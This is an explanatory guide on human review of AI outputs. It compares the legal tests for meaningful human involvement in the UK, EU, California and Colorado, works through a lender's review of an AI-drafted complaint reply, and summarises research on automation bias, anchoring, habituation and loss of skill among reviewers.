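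The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for making automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about those decisions, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some accounts when low ratings continued. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed, so the courts may still change the result.

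### California's privacy rules

California's rules on automated decision-making technology also depend on whether a human was really involved. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* summarises its three parts. A human reviewer must:

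- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output together with other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a company makes a significant decision without such a reviewer, it must assess the risks, notify people before it uses the technology, and give them the right to opt out and obtain information.

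Some critics of California's definition feared that companwould escape the rules with a bare minimum of human involvement, as they said had happened with New York City's law on hiring algorithms. They wanted the definition to require enough time and resources for the review. The California Privacy Protection Agency did not add this requirement because it considers that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it, according to its *FSOR Appendix B*.

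Other commenters thought the test too demanding and proposed that a reviewer should only have to be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without a duty to review each one. The agency rejected this too, although it confirmed that a reviewer need not examine "all" information. It also warned that a business cannot exempt itself from the rules by self-certifying. These replies suggest that an officer who has two minutes for a file that takes ten to analyse would not meet the test, though they are not part of the regulations.

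The lender may never need the test for its loan refusals, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That includes much of the information in a consumer loan file. The rules would still matter when the lender hires staff.

### Colorado: review after a bad outcome

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, including lending decisions. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. A recommendation or a score can meet that definition even if a human makes the final decision. A lender's officer therefore cannot exempt a loan refusal from the law by reviewing it, however thoroughly.

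Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the lender must describe the decision and the part the technology played in it, and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can then ask for a way to correct wrong personal data and for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The statute defines that review in detail. The company must designate a person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and that person:

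- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- "does not default to the system output";
- has enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors that produced it.

The company does not have to give the reviewer source code or other trade secrets. In the lender's case, primary evidence would include the payslips and bank statements. An officer who read only the model's summary of a payslip would probably fail this part of the test, because the summary might contain the mistake the applicant is complaining about.

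The ban on defaulting to the output goes further than requiring the power to disagree, because it covers what the reviewer does. It is also the hardest part to prove, because an officer who reads the file and agrees with the model reaches the same result as one who agrees out of habit. The lender would therefore need some evidence of the officer's reasoning.

A company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The lender might argue that a full second look at a £300 loan costs more than the loan is worth, and it is unclear whether the state would accept that. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, so companies may have little time to adapt to them. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and must usually first give a company 60 days to fix any violation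 that can be fixed.

The act also leaves open whether the first officer can carry out the second review, and nothing in the definition excludes it. But the applicant has a right to reconsideration, and an officer who signed the refusal has a reason to defend it. Using a different officer would therefore be safer for the lender.

### California employment law: review as a condition of acting

California's SB 947 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It would cover the lender's treatment of its own staff, but not its loan refusals. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading,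 the employer may not use that output for the decision.

Suppose the lender uses a model to score recorded calls, and the model flags a call handler for repeatedly giving customers wrong information. If a manager wanted to dismiss the handler mainly because of the score, someone would first have to corroborate the score, for instance by listening to the calls. The dismissal notice would have to state that the lender relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.

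CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written before the bill became law, advised that managers would need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The final text only lists these as examples of supporting information, and it also lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. Rechecking that data can show that the model misread it, but not that the data itself was wrong. If the phone system had attached another employee's calls to the handler's name, the reviewer could listen to every call and still confirm the mistake.

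The act does not define "primarily", so employers will be tempted to describe every score as one factor among many. But once someone shows that an automated system was used to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has the burden of proving either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the act. A manager who kept no notes would struggle to prove either.

### The AI Act: review as a duty of design and staffing

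Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of the risk of automation bias.

Article 26 requires the lender, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The lender must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. It could hardly claim to support an officer's oversight if the officer's manager treats every override as a mistake, even if the officer has formal authority.

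These articles do not generally require a person to approve each output. The Act expressly requires this for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The lender could comply with Article 14 by combining monitoring and intervention, but it would still need to have a person review each credit refusal to stay outside GDPR Article 22, because both laws apply.

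The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules.

### The loan refusal under each law

In this table, the lender has applicants in all of these places. The last column shows what happens if the officer signs the model's recommendation without opening the file.

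| Law | Does it cover the loan refusal? | When must a person review it? | If the officer signs without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Yes | Before every refusal, to avoid the rules on automated decisions | The refusal is solely automated, so the lender needs the safeguards |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Before every refusal, to avoid the prohibition | The refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies |
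| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 | No fixed point; people must be able to oversee the system in use | One signature may not breach the Act, but a pattern suggests that oversight has failed |
| California privacy rules | Often not, because of the exemption for financial data | Before the decision, to avoid the rules | Where the rules apply, the lender owes notice, opt-out and access rights |
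| California SB 947 | No, it covers employee discipline and dismissal | Before the employer acts | The act does not apply |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, from January 2027 | After the refusal, if the applicant asks | The applicant can still request a meaningful review |

### What the tests share, and where they differ

The laws mostly agree on what a reviewer needs. Almost all of them require the reviewer to have authority, and SB 947 has a similar effect because it bars an employer from using an output that its reviewer has found to be misleading. A junior clerk who may only add a comment to the file would fail nearly every law's test. Most of the laws also require competence, meaning either training or the ability to interpret the output, though SB 947 sets no qualifications for the person who corroborates the output.

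The laws also commonly require the reviewer to have certain information, but they differ on where it must come from. Colorado requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output. The UK draft refers to the relevant data and factors, while California's privacy rules refer to relevant information beyond the output. An officer who sees the payslips and a list of the factors behind the model's output would probably satisfy all three.

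Real consideration is harder to put into a rule. The UK draft requires the reviewer to take the relevant factors into account, California's privacy rules require analysis, and Colorado forbids defaulting to the output. The AI Act is weaker here, since a person can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. None of these texts sets a minimum time per case, even though the ICO's inquiry found that the number of applications put managers under pressure.

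The laws differ most in when the review happens and how many cases it covers. Under UK and EU data protection law, reviewing a decision later does not change the fact that it was solely automated when the company made it. Colorado gives people a review after the decision, and only if they ask. Many will not ask, because they do not know that the model made a mistake or do not think a complaint is worth the effort. Reviewing refusals only on request therefore costs a lender much less than reviewing every one, but it leaves more wrong refusals in place.

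To use one procedure in all these places, a lender could have an officer read the original documents and the model's reasons before every refusal, and a different officer reconsider any refusal an applicant disputes. The lender would still have to adapt its notices and records to each law.

### Outputs that the laws leave to company policy

Most medium-risk business output falls outside these tests. All except the AI Act's apply only to decisions about people, and the AI Act adds little for ordinary office work because its oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. The lender's complaint reply is an example. A dispute over a small refund is unlikely to affect a customer as seriously as a refusal of credit, and Colorado excludes tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review of administrative work. Marketing texts, sales forecasts and code generally fall outside the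 tests too.

None of the tests above would therefore stop the lender from sending the model's complaint replies unread. Other laws may make the lender pay for a false promise in a reply, but they do not specify who should check replies or how. The lender has to decide that in its own policy, with more freedom than it has over loan refusals. It could set requirements similar to the legal tests, such as giving complaint handlers access to the customer's account and the power to change the refund, but have them check only some of the replies. The ICO's objection to spot checks concerns significant decisions about people, so it would not normally prevent this.

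## How a review is carried out and recorded

Suppose a customer complains that a lender charged her two £12 late fees, in March and April, although she paid on time. An AI model drafts a reply that apologises for both charges and promises a £24 refund within five working days. The lender puts refund disputes under £50 in its medium risk tier, so a trained employee other than the one who requested the draft must approve it.

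### One review from start to finish

The draft should reach the reviewer with its risk tier, the customer's email and a link to her account. The reviewer first checks that the tier matches the output's intended use. This reply is going to a customer and concerns a small sum, which fits its tier.

The reviewer reads the customer's email and opens her account before reading the AI's draft. The March payment arrived on its due date, but the April payment arrived three days late, so the lender owes the customer a refund of only one fee. The reviewer notes "refund £12, March only". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends writing down a view before seeing the AI's, because people are more likely to agree with a recommendation they see first. The note also leaves an audit trail.

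The reviewer then compares the note with the draft and finds that the refund is £12 too high. The model had used the customer's account of what happened in April. A reviewer who compared the draft only with her email would have missed the error, because the two agreed.

The reviewer next checks the other claims that would do harm if wrong. The lender's refund procedure allows ten working days, so the reviewer must remove the promise of five. The reviewer also confirms the customer's name and the account that will receive the money. A clumsy apology can stay because it does little harm.

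The reviewer can now approve the draft, change it, reject it or escalate it. Here the reviewer only needs to correct the refund and the deadline and add a sentence about the late April payment. If the model had answered from the wrong customer's account, rejecting the draft and starting again would be quicker. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated materials in a university course, recommends training checkers to revise the prompt and regenerate the output instead of approving first drafts. A regenerated draft is a new output, so it needs its own review.

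Reviewers should escalate cases they lack the knowledge or authority to settle. If the customer had mentioned being in hospital in April, the reviewer might pass the complaint to someone who handles vulnerable customers. Recurring faults also need to be escalated. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs from people who watch a system over time and can have it retrained or redesigned. If the model's outputs treat the customer's account as correct in every fee dispute, the lender needs to tell whoever maintains the model, or reviewers will keep making the same correction.

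### How deep the check should go

For medium-tier output, the reviewer can concentrate on the facts, amounts and promises that would cause harm if wrong. For high-tier output, the reviewer should work through the case using the original documents. For a loan refusal, for example, the officer reads the payslips and bank statements, calculates the income, applies the lending criteria and only then compares the result with the model's recommendation.

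The officer should treat the model's stated reasons as claims to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper about policing, cites research showing that a model's written justification often does not reflect the factors that determined its output. If the model gives low income as its reason for recommending a refusal, the officer can use payslips to check whether the income is low, but not whether it was why the model recommended the refusal.

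The check also depends on the kind of output:

| Output | Medium tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Check names, amounts, promises and cited sources | Also read the source documents for anything the text leaves out |
| Score | Check that the inputs are current and belong to the right person | Decide the case from the file, then account for any disagreement with the score |
| Code | Read the change and run the tests | Also write tests for the failures that would do most harm, and have someone who knows the affected system read every line |

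A model's prose can mislead even when every sentence is true, because the model may have omitted evidence or overweighted some of it. A score gives the reviewer much less to inspect, but a tool built to produce one kind of score can come with a measured error rate, and the reviewer can add information the tool lacked.

Unlike most AI outputs, code can be run by the reviewer, but passing its tests is weak evidence that it is fit for use. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, which found that AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unusable. A script that calculates the lender's late fees might pass every test and still charge customers whose due date falls on a bank holiday, because nobody wrote a test for that case.

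### Who may review

A reviewer should be able to do the task without the AI. Otherwise, the reviewer can only judge whether the output sounds right. Reviewers can lose this ability without practice, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they regularly do the work unaided. The lender could have each officer decide one file in twenty without seeing the model's recommendation.

A reviewer needs more than skill. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from earlier research: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly. A company can test for knowledge when it appoints a reviewer, but fatigue and motivation depend on how it organises the work.

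Reviewers need to be able to reject AI outputs in practice. A complaint handler will probably reject fewer drafts if each rejection needs a manager's consent, or if a daily target counts only replies sent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume, and *Verified, not generated* recommends counting checking time in people's workloads.

Reviewers should also be independent of anyone who gains from approval. A salesperson on commission should not review a recommendation to grant a loan. An employee who asked the AI to draft a reply to a complaint has a weaker interest in approving it, because approval finishes the task. But that employee also knows the case best, and a colleague would need time to catch up. That time is reasonable to spend on letters to customers, but not on meeting summaries. For loan refusals, the lender could choose a reviewer from outside the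 team that requested the recommendation.

A second reviewer makes sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, or when the only qualified first reviewer has an interest in the outcome. But requiring two signatures can make each reviewer less careful. When Gaube and colleagues tested their oversight documentation template on a hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The lender could reduce this risk by giving the two reviewers different jobs. For a large business loan, one officer could verify the figures and the other could decide whether they justify a refusal.

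### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Relins and Birks argue that a thorough review of a general-purpose AI's output can take as long as the original work. They contrast language models with tools that do one fixed task, such as estimating the risk of reoffending. That kind of tool produces a score, and a police officer adds context that the tool lacked. A language model that summarises a case file does the analysis that the officer would otherwise have done. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer must either know the correct analysis already, and so not need the summary, or repeat the work.

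They conclude that an organisation can save time only to the extent that it relaxes oversight. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is evidence of how the models behave in specific police tasks.

Faas and colleagues saw something similar in workshops with 12 people with grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing the marks. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one said. On reflection, they preferred to check selected answers, such as those with zero or full marks. The workshops aimed to design better software, so they offer little evidence on how many errors either approach would catch.

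The argument has a gap, because someone can be able to work out an answer without having spent the time to do it. A tool can save time under full review if checking a draft is quicker than doing the job. Let *w* be the time the job takes by hand, *c* the time it takes to check a draft, and *p* the share of drafts so poor that the reviewer has to redo the whole job. The tool saves time when *c* + *pw* is less than *w*.

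Suppose a complaint reply takes 12 minutes to write by hand and 4 minutes to check, and one draft in ten needs redoing. The average time is 4 + 1.2 = 5.2 minutes, less than half the original. A loan decision might take 30 minutes by hand and 27 to check, because the officer has to read the same payslips either way. If one in ten needs redoing, the average time is 27 + 3 = 30 minutes, so the lender saves no time.

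Comparing the cost of checking text with the cost of generating it can mislead. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while AI agents needed over 20 cents to fact-check it. That gap helps explain how drafts can pile up faster than anyone can review them. But to know whether the tool saves work, the lender has to compare checking a reply with having an employee write it.

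Cited facts are often much quicker to check than to find. If a draft says that clause 31 of a loan agreement sets the late fee, the reviewer can read that clause in a minute instead of searching forty pages. The reviewer still has to open the clause, because models sometimes misquote their sources. In *The Checking Problem*, the independent researcher Ahuja (2026) had models summarise real investment fund filings and quote from them, and about 7% of the quoted passages did not appear in the filings. Models were more reliable at extracting set facts. Every model Ahuja tested extracted twelve fields from fund documents without error, although the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones.

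Code falls somewhere between the loan decision and the cited fact. Tests run quickly, but someone still has to think about what they miss.

The policing argument is strongest for summaries of long files and for open-ended analysis. A reviewer can check the ten statements in a summary of a sixty-page file within minutes. But if the model left out a missed mortgage payment, the summary gives no sign of it, and the reviewer may have to read all sixty pages to find it. Searching the file for words such as "arrears" and "default" helps, but only with problems the reviewer has thought of. Open-ended analysis is even harder to check, because there may be no agreed right answer.

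Reviewers could save time if models reliably indicated which parts were doubtful. Ahuja tested this with four models on six document tasks. With a plain tool, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything, so 100% of the output needed review. When the models had to cite a source and state their confidence for each item, the share needing review fell to 49%, and errors in the unreviewed part stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the model recheck its own work cut the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool, and errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 configurations.

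In this small study, stated confidence was almost useless for separating right from wrong in summaries of real filings, scoring 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance. These summaries were also among the outputs that took the most effort to check.

Models also differ in how often they guess when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models, measures this with a factual test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and non-answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate on the test is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

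The 59% rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a 59% rate means about 18 wrong answers among the other 30, and a 4% rate means about one. The test measures recall of facts, whereas the lender's model works mainly from documents it receives, so these rates cannot predict how many complaint replies will be faulty. They do suggest that a reviewer should be suspicious of anything the model added from memory, such as a statement about what consumer law requires.

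The lender can therefore expect to save time on complaint replies, even with full review. On loan decisions, it may save little or no time if officers review properly, and a large saving would be a reason to check whether they do. The lender might still want the model as a second opinion, but it should not then count on needing fewer officers.

### What to put in the record

The record should identify the output and the model version, the tier, the reviewer and the time. It should also say what evidence the reviewer consulted, what changed and why. Here are two possible records of the complaint reply:

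| Field | Thin record | Substantive record |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Reply to complaint 4471 | Reply to complaint 4471, with the model's draft and the final text attached |
| Model | Blank | Name, version and effort setting |
| Tier | Medium | Medium (refund dispute under £50) |
| Reviewer | J. Shah | J. Shah; T. Reid requested the draft |
| Evidence consulted | Blank | Customer's email; March and April payments and fees; refund procedure |
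| View before reading the draft | Blank | Refund £12, March only |
| Changes | Blank | Refund cut from £24 to £12; deadline changed from five to ten working days; April fee explained |
| Reason | "I reviewed this reply" | March payment arrived on its due date, 1 March; April payment was due on 1 April and arrived on 4 April |
| Decision and time | Approved, 14:31 | Approved with changes; opened 14:27, approved 14:31 |

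The thin record contains an attestation, a person's statement that a review took place. Putting their name to it may make some people more careful, but a reviewer who never opened the account could write the same words. The substantive record contains evidence of a review. It includes 4 April, a date that appears in neither the customer's email nor the draft, so the reviewer probably got it from the account.

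Such details matter most when the reviewer agrees with the model. If the draft had promised the right refund, there would be no changes to record, and the payment dates would be the main sign that anyone had checked it. A reviewer could still copy the dates without thinking or have another AI tool fill in the reason, so they are not proof.

The State of Oregon asks for less. Sending a document can count as approving it, and a review log is optional. If an agency keeps a log, it records the reviewer and the content reviewed, and the agency decides separately whether the log needs to be audited. Such a log could leave out the evidence and reasoning behind an approval.

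Doing without a separate record saves staff time. If the lender sends 200 complaint replies a day and each record takes a minute to fill in, that saves more than three hours a day. However, an auditor who looks at the replies a year later will have less evidence of how they were reviewed. The sent folder shows who sent each reply, when, and what it said. If the lender kept the drafts, the auditor can also see what staff changed. For a reply that went out unchanged, the auditor can check the refund against the account again, but cannot tell whether the handler ever did.

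Oregon's approach is sensible for meeting summaries, as few people will need to know who checked them. For complaint replies, the lender could have its software fill in the details it already holds and ask the reviewer only for the initial view and a one-line reason. Loan refusals need the full record, and the lender may have a legal duty to keep one.

*Verified, not generated* also recommends logging the review time and number of changes for each item, so that a decline in checking can be noticed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that a company could reuse it to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know that managers track their time may leave a file open longer without reading more of it.

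### What software can enforce

Software can hold back an output until the record exists. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related mechanism they call action gating, in which an AI agent cannot take a consequential step until someone has explicitly verified it. In the lender's complaint system, the draft would wait in a queue with the send function disabled. When the reviewer approves it, the software would check that the reviewer is on the approved list, is not the person who requested the draft, and has completed the required fields. It would then release that exact text. If anyone edited the reply after approval, the software would cancel the approval and return the reply to the queue.

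Software can also do some of the checks. It could flag any promised refund larger than the fees shown as paid on the customer's account. In the example, this check would have missed the mistake, because the customer had paid £24 in fees. Whether the lender owed her the April fee depended on when her payment arrived, and the software would need another rule to check that.

The design of the approval screen can undermine the lender's rule that each output be approved separately. In the grading workshops, two of the four groups deliberately gave the overseer a single button to finish the task instead of a decision button for each test. This may discourage people from regrading everything, but it leaves no separate approval for each test.

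A gate cannot make a reviewer think about the case. Reviewers can type "checked" in a required reason field or paste the same sentence every time, and requiring them to open the account before approving shows only that the page was on the screen. Staff can also avoid the gate by copying a draft into an ordinary email. The lender can make this harder by allowing staff to send complaint replies only through the complaint system, but it will then need another way to send urgent replies when that system is down.

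## Why reviewers approve faulty output

A reviewer can have the right documents, enough authority and a well-designed approval screen, and still approve a wrong output. Researchers studied this problem in aviation and medicine long before they could test it with language models. It has several causes, which need different remedies. For example, a reviewer who trusts the model too much needs different help from one whose manager complains about every rejection.

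### Following wrong advice and missing what the system did not flag

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI risks, describes both errors in aviation and task monitoring. At the lender, an officer makes the first error by accepting a refusal based on a misread payslip, and the second by granting a loan because the model raised no concern about a forged bank statement. An approval screen that shows only the model's output does little to prevent the second error.

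In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance to how people allocate their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of a heart rhythm disorder in a quarter of cases.

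Experience only partly protects reviewers from approving faulty output. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

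### Professionals who received faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether faulty advice from a language model would mislead physicians trained in AI. The 44 participants had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical publication.

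Some of that difference may reflect a lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice and no group worked without AI. The trial also cannot show whether the course was useful, because everyone took it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes another experiment, in which teachers received a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score and were told that either an AI or a human had assigned it. The sample was more than 1,300 teachers in Greece (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). The score was always five out of ten, but some of the work deserved an eight and some a two. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct one if they thought an AI had assigned the score. When it was too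 lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The teachers had a checklist showing which parts of each answer were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out. They rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet deferred more to its harsh scores than to a colleague's. Younger and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. For the lender, a recommended refusal is the equivalent of a harsh grade. If loan officers also read strictness as competence, they will miss the errors that hurt applicants most. However, the study did not test loan officers, and one grading task is a narrow basis for predicting what they would do.

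Auditors may check less when they did not do the work themselves. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which auditors came across a warning sign of fraud while using a data analysis. Of those who had developed the analysis, 54% said more work was needed and raised the issue with their boss or the client's management. Only 26% of those who had inherited the analysis said more work was needed. The reviewer of an AI draft is in a similar position because they also inherit finished work.

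There is less evidence about lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found only a handful of academic evaluations of legal AI. They covered subjects such as invented facts, errors in research tools and whether law professors preferred AI answers, but not how often practising lawyers catch wrong answers.

### Anchoring on a fluent draft

Anchoring is the tendency of a first answer to influence later judgement. It can also happen when people review a colleague's draft, so it does not depend on trust in machines. A language model's draft may be an especially strong anchor because it is complete and well written. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

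A ready answer also makes people less willing to admit that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice would usually be wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, AI access cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. The effect persisted when the advice appeared unrequested, as it would in most review software.

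The experiments are relevant to escalation, but they do not show how well people check a draft against a file, because participants could not look up the films. An officer who cannot tell from the payslips whether an applicant's bonus is permanent should say so and ask. If the screen shows a confident recommendation, the officer may not notice that the question is still open.

Citations can make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, and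 in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the cases that had them may have been harder. The result is still plausible, because a source can be real and relevant while the conclusion is wrong. For example, the model may correctly quote the lender's income threshold but misread the applicant's income.

### Extra work and rewards for speed

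Reviewers may also approve faulty output because rejecting it takes more effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each paired with a figure said to come from an AI, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

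Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the other half, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures without making them less accurate overall.

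Officers' greater reluctance to overrule the model is a problem for the lender if wrongly refusing loans does more harm than making unnecessary corrections. The lender's approval screen could easily cause that reluctance by requiring a written reason only when an officer disagrees with the model. Requiring a reason either way would remove the difference in effort.

The participants also caught some kinds of error more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules. A loan officer might similarly notice a wrong name but miss a misapplied lending rule.

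Reviewers may also be under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples with AI advice, and in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the errors larger. Neither experiment reproduces a workplace where managers praise fast approvals and question rejections. Such a workplace would give reviewers a lasting reason to approve, whatever they think of the AI.

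### Habituation after a run of good outputs

A reviewer who has approved fifty good outputs may check the next one less carefully. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of people reviewing code from AI agents. They used records of pull requests (proposed code changes) from public software projects over about seven months in 2025. The sample was 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests.

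The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half and found that the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Individual approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%. Among reviewers whose rate moved by at least five percentage points, it rose for 65% and fell for 35%.

The rise also varied by agent:

| Coding agent | Repeat reviewers | Change in approval rate, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
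|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Among the individual agents, the evidence of a rise is strong for Copilot alone, the only one whose interval excludes zero. Few people reviewed Codex or Cursor repeatedly, and the data cannot rule out a large change in either direction for those two.

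Yu and colleagues measured effort by counting the comments that reviewers attached to particular lines of code. The average fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. People whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the code was getting better. Developers updated all four agents during 2025, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults should approve more. Yu and colleagues found that the typical pull request did not get smaller, so the later ones were not obviously easier to review. Reviewers also had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. But neither check measures quality, so they don't rule out better agent code, which would produce the same pattern.

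Reviewers may write fewer comments because they look less closely or because the code has fewer faults, so the drop in comments is weaker evidence of habituation than Yu and colleagues think. They argue that reviewers who had only gained trust would have kept inspecting as closely. The typical time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue and does not show how long anyone spent reading.

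The researchers found that approval rose and commenting fell, but they had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not tell whether more faults got through. They acknowledge that the extra approvals would be rational if the agents had improved. A company could find out whether its own reviewers are letting more faults through by placing known faults in the review queue.

### Loss of skill

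A reviewer who has lost the skill to find a fault would miss it however long the review took, whereas a habituated reviewer could find it by looking properly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are to step in when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents repeat the pattern. They cite studies linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and less ability to notice abnormalities. They add that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Their position paper draws on other fields, so it gives no estimate of how fast a corporate reviewer loses skill. The risk at the lender is probably greatest among new officers, who may never have assessed an application without a recommendation in front of them.

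### Whether a reviewer improves on the AI

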